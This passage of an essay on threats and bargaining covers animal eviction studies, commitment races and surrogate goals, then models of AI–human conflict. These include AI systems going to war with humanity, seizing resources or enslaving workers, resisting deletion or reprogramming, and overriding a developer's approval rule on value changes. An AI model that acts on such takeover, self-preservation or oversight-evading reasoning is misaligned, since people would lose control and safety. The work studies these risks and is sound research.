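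Neighbouring states fight more than other pairs of states. Reed and Chiba (2010), in *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, attribute most of neighbours' conflicts to their responding differently from other states to the same conditions. Differences in trade, alliances, democracy and the balance of military power explain only some of the conflicts. A measure of closeness based on trade or alliances would therefore miss much of what makes neighbours fight.

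All three studies deal with disputes and wars. A dispute may include a threat, but a threat that settles a matter quietly may not be counted as a dispute, so these results cannot show how often neighbours threaten each other.

### More to withhold

Close parties can threaten to end the relationship itself. If Bob also earns $50 a month from dealing with Alice, her leaving would cost him $2,500, more than the $1,000 she wants. But leaving would cost her $2,500 too. If another partner offered her $45 a month, leaving would cost her only $250. If another offered her $60, she would gain by leaving, and Bob would have to improve her terms by $10 a month to keep her. An alternative affects a bargain only if it is better than what the party would get from bargaining, a rule economists call the outside option principle.

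Cant and Johnstone apply the principle to animals that breed in groups. In their model, a dominant and a subordinate animal compete for a larger share of the young. The more effort they put into competing, the fewer young they can raise. The dominant can evict the subordinate, and the subordinate can leave.

Suppose a dominant and a subordinate are equally strong and could raise three young together if neither competed. Alone, the dominant could raise one and the subordinate would average half of one. If they are unrelated, the model's equations imply that competition wastes half of what they could produce, leaving each with 0.75. The dominant would do better alone, so to avoid eviction the subordinate has to compete less, until the dominant gets one. The subordinate still gets 0.73 because less is wasted.

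If they are siblings, each counts the other's young as half its own. They compete less and waste only a quarter, so each raises 1.125 young and the arrangement is worth 1.69 to each. Eviction would be worth only 1.25 to the dominant, and leaving only 1 to the subordinate, so neither threat is credible. Cant and Johnstone therefore predict that threats to leave or evict matter least in productive groups of close relatives, and most among unrelated animals or in short-lived partnerships.

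In this context, biologists use "threat" to mean what one animal would do if another went too far, whether or not it gives any warning. Such threats are hard to study because the group looks peaceful when they work. Researchers can reveal them by making an animal break the rules.

Small coral-dwelling gobies, *Paragobiodon xanthosomus*, live in groups in which each fish is noticeably smaller than the one ranked above it. Cant describes how Wong and colleagues paired fish of different sizes in the laboratory. When the size gap was large, the bigger fish tolerated the smaller one. When the gap was smaller than any seen in natural groups, the bigger fish drove the other out. In a second experiment, subordinates complied with this threat of eviction and stopped feeding as they approached the size at which they were likely to be driven out. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt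 aggression* points out that larger fish very rarely have to carry out the threat in nature.

Threats to leave can also work between unrelated partners. Cleaner fish eat parasites off other fish, but would rather bite the fish. In the laboratory, they quickly became more cooperative when taking their preferred food from a plate made the plate move away. By contrast, experiments that changed the alternatives available to subordinates in a social bee and a cichlid fish found no effect on how group members shared reproduction. The model predicts this result for close relatives, but it could also arise because the animals did not know how good their alternatives were.

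### Why the same threat fails in mongooses

Banded mongooses breed in groups of relatives, and older females often violently evict younger ones. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, recorded 31 eviction events in Uganda, in which older females drove out 186 others. Pregnant females were more likely to be evicted, which should have given younger females a reason to avoid breeding. But they were no less likely to breed when the group contained many females, which is when evictions were most common. This test would not detect females that held back equally at all times.

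The threat may fail because eviction is often reversible. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined the group, 25 had lost their litters before they returned. Older females also evict many that are not pregnant, which makes q too high in Myerson's p − q. A goby has an easier task because it only has to watch the fish immediately below it, and an evicted goby has almost no chance of joining another group. The difference between the two species therefore may not depend on how closely group members are related.

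Thompson, Cant and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining negative kin discrimination in a cooperative mammal society*, analysed 29 eviction attempts and found that dominant mongooses were more likely to target close female relatives, contrary to the usual argument. They found no sign that this was a way of avoiding inbreeding, or that close relatives did more harm to the dominants' own breeding.

Their explanation is that relatives put up less resistance. An attacker pays c₁ to attempt a selfish act that would gain it b₁ and cost the victim b₂. If their relatedness is r and the victim does not resist, the act is worthwhile when

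b₁ − c₁ − r × b₂ > 0.

This is the same calculation as Alice's, with r in place of her five cents. But the victim also counts part of the attacker's gain as its own, so it gives in if it would lose more than b₂ − r × b₁ by resisting. If b₁ and b₂ are 1, c₁ is 0.25 and the victim would lose 0.75 by resisting, it gives in only when r is above 0.25. The attacker should therefore target relatives with r between 0.25 and 0.75, rather than more distant ones.

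The data also fit this account because relatedness did not affect whether dominants targeted younger females, which are less able to resist, or killed newborn pups, which cannot resist. These were attacks rather than threats, but the same reasoning applies to any demand that the target can refuse.

If Alice and Bob each counted the other's money at half its value, Bob would pay if he thought there was a 5% chance that she would press the button, instead of 10%. But pressing it would cost Alice $5,500, and his payment would be worth only $500 to her. Her concern for him weakens the threat more than his concern for her strengthens it, because the button destroys much more than she can collect. By contrast, a mongoose that meets resistance loses only the effort of trying. Close parties should therefore be most at risk from demands that take little effort to make and do little damage if they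 fail. The risk is even greater when only one party cares about the other, because the party that cares less can bargain harder.

### What a direct test would have to count

None of these studies varies social distance and counts the resulting threats, so the claim that people threaten distant parties more readily is an inference. The Virginia Tech experiment recorded every message and response, so a similar design could test the claim. Experimenters could pair some participants with friends and others with strangers. To separate the four parts of distance, they could also vary whether partners would play again, whether mutual acquaintances would learn what happened, and how much each partner knew about the other's past choices. They could measure concern beforehand by asking participants to share money with their partner.

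Friends might even turn out to punish more, if anger comes from disappointed expectations and people expect more from a friend.

The experimenters would also have to record compliance and punishment separately, because friends and strangers could carry out the same share of their threats for different reasons, like the two governments that each carried out 2% of theirs.

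## Threats between agents that can predict each other and commit

Friends and relatives can often guess how one of them would respond to a threat, and computer programs that could read each other's code might know for certain. If both parties predicted each other perfectly, it seems neither would ever carry out a threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* argues in a footnote that a threatener who foresees compliance will not have to carry out the threat, and one who foresees defiance will not make it. Bluffs would disappear too, because the target would see through them.

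The argument largely holds even when predictions are slightly inaccurate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Bobs would pay and 500 would refuse, and Alice predicts 95% of each group correctly. If she threatens only those she expects to pay, she makes 500 threats. She is bound to press the button after a refusal, so she has to carry out 25 of them.

If her later targets can also predict her, she can't build a reputation by threatening a Bob who she knows will refuse. They already know what she would do to them, so they learn nothing from seeing her press the button and have no new reason to fear her.

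The argument does not settle who gets the money. Bob's answer depends on what he expects Alice to do, and her decision depends on what she expects him to do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two outcomes that seem equally plausible. In one, Alice foresees that Bob will refuse and leaves him alone. In the other, she verifiably commits to pressing the button if he refuses, and Bob foresees this and pays. Nobody presses the button in either case, but Bob loses $1,000 in the second.

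The argument also assumes that Alice looks at Bob's policy before she commits herself, and she may do better not to look.

### Committing without looking

A commenter on *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that a threatener could commit to threatening its target even if the target has bound itself to refuse, and could make this commitment believable by never reading the target's code. The target could also commit to refusing without reading the threatener's code. If both do so, the threatener makes its threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. The commenter adds that real AI systems may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them from their code.

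Game theorists study readable policies with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda describes how Tennenholtz (2004) used them to solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program.

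Readable policies do not resolve Alice and Bob's game as neatly. Suppose Alice will always press the button if Bob refuses, and her only choice is whether to read his policy before she threatens him.

| | Bob refuses every threat | Bob pays if Alice would press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice looks, and threatens only a Bob who would pay | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Alice threatens Bob without looking | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

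If Bob's policy is already fixed, Alice can only gain by looking at it, but she can lose by looking if Bob reads her policy before choosing his own. In that case, he refuses to pay if she is going to look, because he then keeps $10,000 instead of $9,000, and pays if she is not, because refusing would cost him everything. Not looking therefore earns her $1,000. If Bob commits to refusing and Alice reads that before she has committed herself, she leaves him alone. Whichever party commits first wins, provided the other finds out before committing. If both commit before finding out, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000.

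Being worse at predicting can be an advantage. Suppose Bob can read Alice's policy but she cannot read his. If she commits to threatening him, he sees this and gives in. If he commits to refusing, she does not see it, so she is not deterred. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports this argument and compares the advantage to that of moving first. By the same reasoning, if Alice can read Bob's policy but he cannot read hers, he can protect himself by committing to refuse, because she will see that he has done so.

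The worse predictor has this advantage only if it can commit, and loses it if the better predictor has already committed, because a party that can no longer change its response gains nothing from predicting the other's commitment. Better prediction also has a benefit that this two-party example leaves out: if Alice could predict many people in Bob's position, she could pick out those who would pay.

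### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when everyone understands the advantage of committing first. Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by the consequences of their actions both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to anyone who has credibly committed first. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, although all of them would benefit from learning more about one another before committing.

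Here, an agent commits "first" if the other agent has learned of its commitment by the time the other makes its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. If Alice bound herself last year and Bob bound himself this morning without knowing about her commitment, she gained nothing by committing earlier.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the other uses a rival solution by Kalai and Smorodinsky. Years later they meet and go to war. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 acres and the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 acres each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 67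 acres for the first and 33 for the second. If the first has committed to fight for its share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, and the second for its share under Nash's, their claims total 117 acres.

The unions, employers and states discussed earlier can also lock themselves into incompatible demands. Kokotajlo expects the danger to be greater for software because it could bind itself by changing its code, whereas people can rarely make a lifelong vow at will. He also thinks concern for reputation might restrain software agents less. He answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster by arguing that the pressure to commit early pushes them to commit before they have thought it through. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

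Agents would benefit from being able to withdraw commitments that turn out to clash, but each may be afraid to be the only one that can. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. If one promised to drop its demand if they clashed, the other could exploit this by demanding more, so both may prefer to make their demands unconditional.

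*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can escape another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. A note later added at the top reports a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

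### How decision theories treat a threat

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions, and different theories recommend different choices for a target whose decision the threatener may have predicted. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its actions would cause, as Alice and Bob did in their original game. It therefore gives in to credible threats, but has trouble making credible threats of its own unless it can bind itself to carrying them out.

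Evidential decision theory considers what an action would be evidence of. If Alice is good at predicting Bob, his disposition to refuse is evidence that she won't threaten him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that he should refuse if this makes a threat sufficiently less likely. However, this reasoning seems to work only while Bob doesn't know whether she has threatened him. Once he has received the threat, refusing can't be evidence that she never sent it. He would then give in, unless he thought his answer was also evidence about later threats.

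An updateless agent avoids this difficulty by working out which policy would have been best before it knew anything about its situation, and then following that policy whatever happens. It can therefore refuse a threat even after the threat has been made. But refusing is not always the best policy. Suppose Alice reads Bob's policy correctly with probability a, and threatens him only if she thinks he will pay. A policy of paying costs him a × $1,000 on average, and a policy of refusing costs him (1 − a) × $10,000. Refusing is better only if a is above 91%. At 95%, paying costs $950 on average and refusing costs $500. At 80%, paying costs $800 and refusing costs $2,000. Similarly, suppose some Alices read his policy perfectly and threaten only Bobs who would pay, while the rest threaten everyone without looking. Refusing is then better only if fewer than 10% of Alices threaten everyone.

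The updateless Bob's policy therefore depends on what he believed about threateners at the start, and he will not change it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. An updateless Alice may also press the button after a refusal, without any device to bind her, if she judges in advance that this is the best policy. So even when both agents are updateless, Bob can refuse and Alice can carry out her threat. Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to rush into it.

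Evidential and updateless agents may also have a reason not to make threats. If Alice thinks that other agents reason as she does, her decision to threaten Bob is evidence that somebody will threaten her. Suppose she evaluates a policy of making threats as if she were equally likely to be the threatener or the target. The policy gains her $1,000 half the time and costs her $1,000 the other half, so on average she breaks even, and any threat that fails leaves her worse off. This argument requires a strong correlation between her decision and those of other agents.

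### Giving in with a chosen probability

Bob can make threats unprofitable without always refusing. If he pays less than a third of the time, Alice loses on average by threatening him, even if she is certain to press the button when he refuses. Suppose he pays 32% of the time and lets her see this policy. If she reads it, she leaves him alone, just as she would if he never paid. If she threatens him without reading it, he loses $7,120 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

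Bob can pay more often when the threat would cost Alice more to carry out. If pressing the button cost her $9,000, he could pay almost 90% of the time. The policy is therefore most useful when carrying out the threat would hurt both sides badly, as in the game of chicken.

The same method can soften disagreements about what is fair. Suppose someone offers Bob $4 out of $10 and he thinks $5 would be fair. If he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer, who keeps $6 when he accepts, averages slightly less than the $5 they would have kept by offering him half. In the dispute over 100 acres, the second party could accept the first's claim to 67 acres slightly less than 75% of the time. The first party would then average just under 50 acres, so it could not gain by exaggerating what it thinks is fair, and the two would fight about a quarter of the time instead of always.

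Bob needs to know a good deal about Alice to choose the right probability of paying. If pressing the button costs her only $100, a threat against a Bob who pays 32% of the time gains her $252 on average. If he cannot estimate her cost, he has to pay less often or not at all. The policy also doesn't help against a warning. A lender who would rather repossess a house than go unpaid will repossess it if the borrower doesn't pay, whatever rule the borrower uses to decide when to pay. Bob also has a commitment problem, because once he has randomly drawn a refusal and knows that Alice will press the button, he would rather pay.

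### Surrogate goals

Bob might instead accept that threats will sometimes fail and try to make the failures harmless. Suppose he hands his decisions to a software agent and programs it to give the same weight to losing a worthless token as to losing his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to destroy the token. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing he values.

Such an added goal is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it and first published it in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that fears for its life and comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres almost never exist, so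 the new goal does not affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it.

The agent must respond to threats against the token just as it would to threats against the money. Suppose it pays 80% of the time in both cases, and destroying the token costs Alice $490 instead of $500.

| What Alice threatens | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's money | $700 | $2,800 |
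| The token | $702 | $800 |

Bob still pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal does not protect him from extortion. But he no longer suffers when a threat fails, and Alice is slightly better off too. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, contrast this with a commitment never to give in, which harms the threatener. When they tried to give language-model agents such a goal, simple instructions worked less well than fine-tuning or a procedure that first translated the surrogate threat into an ordinary one.

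Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the token. If she thinks it is a trick, she will threaten the money, and Bob will be no worse off than before, because his agent still cares about the money as well. Once the agent has the new goal, it has a reason to keep quiet about it, since telling anyone invites threats against the token. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Making the agent's code readable or building the goal in from the start would also help.

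Even if Alice believes in the goal, she has no reason to prefer threatening the token if both threats cost her the same, so the table makes that threat slightly cheaper. Bob could instead make the agent less willing to pay when she threatens the money. But then an Alice who had not noticed the token would face a more stubborn agent, with Bob's real money at stake. She could also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann's remedy is a goal without an upper limit, such as one that makes larger spheres worse, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere.

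A surrogate goal could also attract more threats. If destroying the token cost Alice only $50, she would gain from a threat whenever the chance of compliance was above 5%, compared with 33% when she had to threaten the money. Courts and Bob's friends might punish her for ruining him but not for destroying a token, which would make threatening the token even more attractive. Baumann concludes that the new goal should leave threats about as attractive as they were. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish Bob for adopting it, and they could do so only by harming things he already cares about. The right balance is hard to find in advance because, for example, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that in most cases at least one side will not know exactly how attractive each threat is.

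Finally, an agent that has come to care about the token has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, and then to protect that goal with a third. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target may end up giving away much more than it would with only one surrogate goal. Baumann suggests that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals at all, because it could follow a policy of treating threats against the token as serious.

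### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal that works as intended is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and harms nobody. A change in how parties bargain is a "safe" Pareto improvement if this holds whatever their original strategies, and the parties can know it does without having to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

Such agreement can be impossible to reach, as a game of chicken shows. Suppose two drivers each get −9 if both drive straight and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects to drive straight while the other swerves, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss.

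They might instead agree to make crashes less harmful, but this can backfire. When neither expects the other to give way, each dares one time in six in equilibrium, and both average 2.67. If each got 0 from a crash instead of −9, they would each dare two times in three, crash 44% of the time instead of 3%, and average 1.67.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by improving all outcomes together. In their version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But the drivers can agree to choose between "dare" and "swerve" on paper, then act in the real game as the result requires and pay each other.

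| What they write | Original game | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes in the real game and the first gives the second 3 of its 8. Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Halving all the payoffs and adding the same amount to each does not change which gambles a driver prefers, so both have reason to write down what they would have done originally. They still both dare about 3% of the time, but no outcome is worse for either, and their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. The guarantee depends on both drivers treating the new game exactly like the old one.

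Without the option of conceding, the drivers could bring in an outsider. They agree to swerve whatever they write, and to pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff their written choices would originally have given. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, but swerving gives each of them 3, so 24 units are left over. The drivers cannot keep these units, because they would then dare more often, but they can sell an outsider the right to receive them. The buyer is only betting on what the drivers write, and one who expects both to write "dare" one time in 36 should be willing to pay 24/36, or about 0.67, which the drivers share.

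Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements of this kind substantially more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to adopt, so they may have to bargain over that choice too.

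### Will the parties agree to them in time?

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. It plans to test when current models endorse commitments that would rule out such arrangements, study which conditions make parties willing to take part, and prepare AI assistants to help with the research. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep these arrangements possible where doing so takes little effort.

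One arrangement it discusses is renegotiation. Suppose one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. Under renegotiation, each keeps its demand, but they agree that if bargaining fails, they will fight for control without the device. This safer fallback applies only if both have agreed to renegotiate.

Each side may still fear that a safer fallback will make the other greedier, as it did the drivers when a crash did no harm. The agenda therefore considers two conditions that a party might require its counterpart to meet. Participation independence means that the counterpart demands the same whether or not the party takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that the counterpart demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the party would not take part. An AI that demands 60%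 whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study agents whose programs can respond to each other's code. According to the Center's agenda, they show that under certain assumptions each agent would choose a form of renegotiation that leaves it no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the example, the first AI would get 20% by conceding and the second would get 50%. A fallback that gave them these shares would waste 30%, but neither could gain by provoking a conflict instead of conceding. The result assumes that the agents commit independently, can verify how the other's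 program would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect anyone who opts out to bargain harder against those who take part. The Center is still studying how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

Timing may matter even more for surrogate goals. If Bob's agent adopts the token before deciding how firmly to resist threats, it has something to lose when it decides. But if Bob knows the agent will adopt the token and first binds it to refuse 90% of threats, he risks nothing of his own in choosing that figure, so Alice has reason to reject the arrangement and threaten his money instead.

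A precaution taken for other reasons could also rule out surrogate goals. The Center's example is a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any human, and thinks this would add little risk. But the AI would then have to judge for itself whether a change to its values was a surrogate goal, and the developer's rule exists because such judgements may be wrong.

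## Power differences and threats involving AI systems

Prediction and commitment matter less when one side is so strong that it hardly needs the other's consent. If AI systems became as powerful as humanity, or much more powerful, they might threaten people, trade with them or take what they wanted. Humans have the same options while they are the stronger side.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason about what we will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He expects the goals to conflict partly because developers cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, and partly because resources and autonomy help with almost any goal, so AI systems would compete with people for them. He thinks the argument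 applies equally to a single system, a swarm of copies or a coalition.

Suppose the two sides can either divide $100 or go to war over it. War destroys a share d of the money, and the AI side wins the rest with probability p. War is then worth p(1 − d) × $100 to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) × $100 to the human side.

| AI side's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | AI side needs at least | Human side needs at least | Left to bargain over |
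|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| 90% | 20% | $72 | $8 | $20 |
| 99% | 20% | $79.20 | $0.80 | $20 |
| 99% | 1% | $98.01 | $0.99 | $1 |

A power gap does not cause a war by itself. In the third row, humans would almost certainly lose a war, but the AI side still gains by settling, though humans may get very little. In the last row, war would waste so little that there is hardly anything to bargain over. Goldstein does not apply the model to systems dramatically stronger than humans, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero. He compares such systems to people stepping on anthills. At that point, the stronger side takes what it wants instead of making threats, as Alice would if she could break into Bob's safe.

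### Why humans and AI systems might fail to settle

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the money, no settlement satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. Goldstein expects some people to regard AI systems as tools that could never win a war, and so to put humanity's chance at 100%. Bargaining would then fail if the AI side put its own chance above 25%.

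Goldstein gives several reasons why the outcome would be hard to predict. Nobody has fought such a war before, test scores can't be converted into chances of victory, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. This uncertainty would also make bluffs harder to detect. But uncertainty alone does not prevent a settlement, since two sides that each put their chances at 50% could still agree. His argument therefore also depends on the two sides erring in opposite directions, which he thinks is likely because they may analyse the same evidence differently.

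Rapid growth in AI capabilities could cause a war even if humans and AI systems agreed about each side's odds of winning. Suppose the two sides have $100 to divide now and another $100 later, and a war now would decide who gets both. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later, and war destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × $200 = $144 to humans. If they wait, the AI side can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × $100 = $72 from fighting later, so it will leave humans at most $28 of the second $100. Even if it gave them all of the first $100, they would end up with at most $128, so they do better by attacking now.

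The AI side would promise humans $50 of the later money to avoid war, and both sides would prefer that deal to fighting. But once the AI side had become stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise. If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 60%, the problem would disappear, because the AI side would have to leave humans up to $68 later. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually, but he worries more about sudden jumps in ability and about AI systems that improve themselves.

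Humans could threaten to attack unless AI systems stopped improving. But the two sides would then be bargaining over power, because an AI system that accepted a limit on its abilities, or a switch that let people turn it off, would be weaker in every later negotiation. Before agreeing, it would need an assurance that humans would not use this advantage to demand more.

The two sides might also find it hard to limit a war once it had begun. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

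Human enemies can use familiar limits, such as sparing cities, partly because each side has cities that the other could attack in return. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. People would then have nothing comparable to threaten. Goldstein suggests creating comparable targets, for example by giving AI systems their own territory or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster.

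### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal penalties would not deter AI systems under current law, because the systems have no assurance that obeying will spare them. An AI system is its owner's property, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or shut it down. If the system expects this whether or not it obeys the law, the threat of a further penalty gives it no added reason to obey. In Myerson's terms, p and q are both close to 1, so p − q is close to zero.

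In one model, humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

One proposed remedy is a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. With that protection, an AI system that worked for humans might get 1,500 and leave them 3,500, so it would obey, since attacking would get it only 1,000. But if attacking a side that does not fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. The AI system would need at least 1,000 to obey, and humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. Humans' promise of this protection would also be hard to believe, because the more generous it was, the more they would gain by breaking it.

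Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein do not expect a contract to keep the peace directly, because if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, there might be no court or claimant left to enforce it.

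This calculation treats distant trades as being as valuable as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000. Peace is worth more than a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A discount that low may be realistic if the parties trade many times a day, but peace still depends on how much they can gain from trading and how soon.

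Even with trade, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side that thought the other was more than 50% likely to attack should attack too. That threshold would rise to about 83% if trade were worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights could also help with this problem by showing that humans mean to cooperate.

The rights would also make smaller threats useful. An AI system with property can be fined, and one that earns money from contracts can be barred from some markets. A court can match these penalties to the offence and spare a system that obeys the law, which lowers q.

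### How large can the gap become?

People and AI systems might still trade even if AI systems became better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers more efficiently than people could, but it pays people to do so because the maintenance would take computing power that it could use to find primes. This is an example of what economists call comparative advantage, where people do the work for which they have to give up the least other output.

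The argument depends on what the AI system is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so a system short of chips can gain by hiring people. But people do need energy. If energy were scarce, a system that used it more efficiently than people would save energy by doing the work itself, and could save more by leaving people with none. A large power gap could therefore lead to trade when chips are scarce and seizure when energy is.

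Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation would fail only with a very powerful system that could win while losing almost nothing or had nothing to gain from human work. Humans could delay this failure by making war more destructive to things AI systems value. For example, a mechanism could cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, which might hurt AI systems much more than people. In the last row of the first table, if humans could ensure that war destroyed half of the $100 instead of 1%, the AI side would expect $49.50 from fighting instead of $98.01. Making the mechanism automatic would make the threat credible, but it could also go off by accident, just as the bombers might have missed a recall message.

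The rights could make matters worse if an AI system used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to reproduce freely or keep their activities private. They still think the rights would probably reduce the danger overall, because they model the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, in which conflict is practically certain without the rights. They acknowledge that the starting point might instead resemble chicken, or a game in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Peace is possible in those games without the rights, so there would be more reason to worry about the extra power the rights give AI systems.

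### A dominant AI that depends on human work

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and may be too strong for any government to punish. The system wants zinc, which humans produce.

While humans can still punish an AI system for theft, it trades with them if they would rather bear the burden of punishing it than tolerate the theft, and otherwise it steals. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If it is too strong to punish and has no rivals, people can't do this, but taking everything today would still give them less reason to produce tomorrow.

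Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 units of zinc now and 10 in each later period, while a moderate tax yields 30 in every period. If δ is the value the system puts on a unit one period from now, relative to a unit today, taxing is better when

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He calls the result a rational autocrat. It takes part of what people make and gives nothing in return, and he accepts that the same logic could lead it to enslave people while keeping them healthy enough to work.

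Patience protects people only if the system needs them to keep producing. If it could seize the mines and run them with machines that yielded 40 units a period, it would get more in every period than it would from the tax, however patient it was. Thompson's answer relies on comparative advantage, so it has the same weakness as the argument about primes. A patient system might even be more willing to pay to replace human workers, because it would enjoy the savings for longer.

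His bleakest case is a system that has only one chance to take the zinc. People know that it will steal any surplus, so they produce only what they need themselves. If the system is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. For example, if the zinc is worth 50 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40 now, it will pay if it considers a unit of value on delivery to be worth at least 0.8 of a unit now. The refusal to produce is closer to a warning than a threat, since people would lose by producing a surplus for the system to steal.

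But in this game the system can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. It cannot make them produce more by threatening to hurt them. Adding that option could change the result, because the system might frighten people into producing zinc that does not exist yet and so cannot be stolen. Threats should therefore be most useful to a dominant party when it wants something that depends on the target's effort or choice, such as work, information or consent.

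### States with a decisive advantage in AI

A state could also gain overwhelming power by developing AI before its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are unsure whether AI could ever give the United States an advantage that large, since the country would have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, even if the fear was mistaken.

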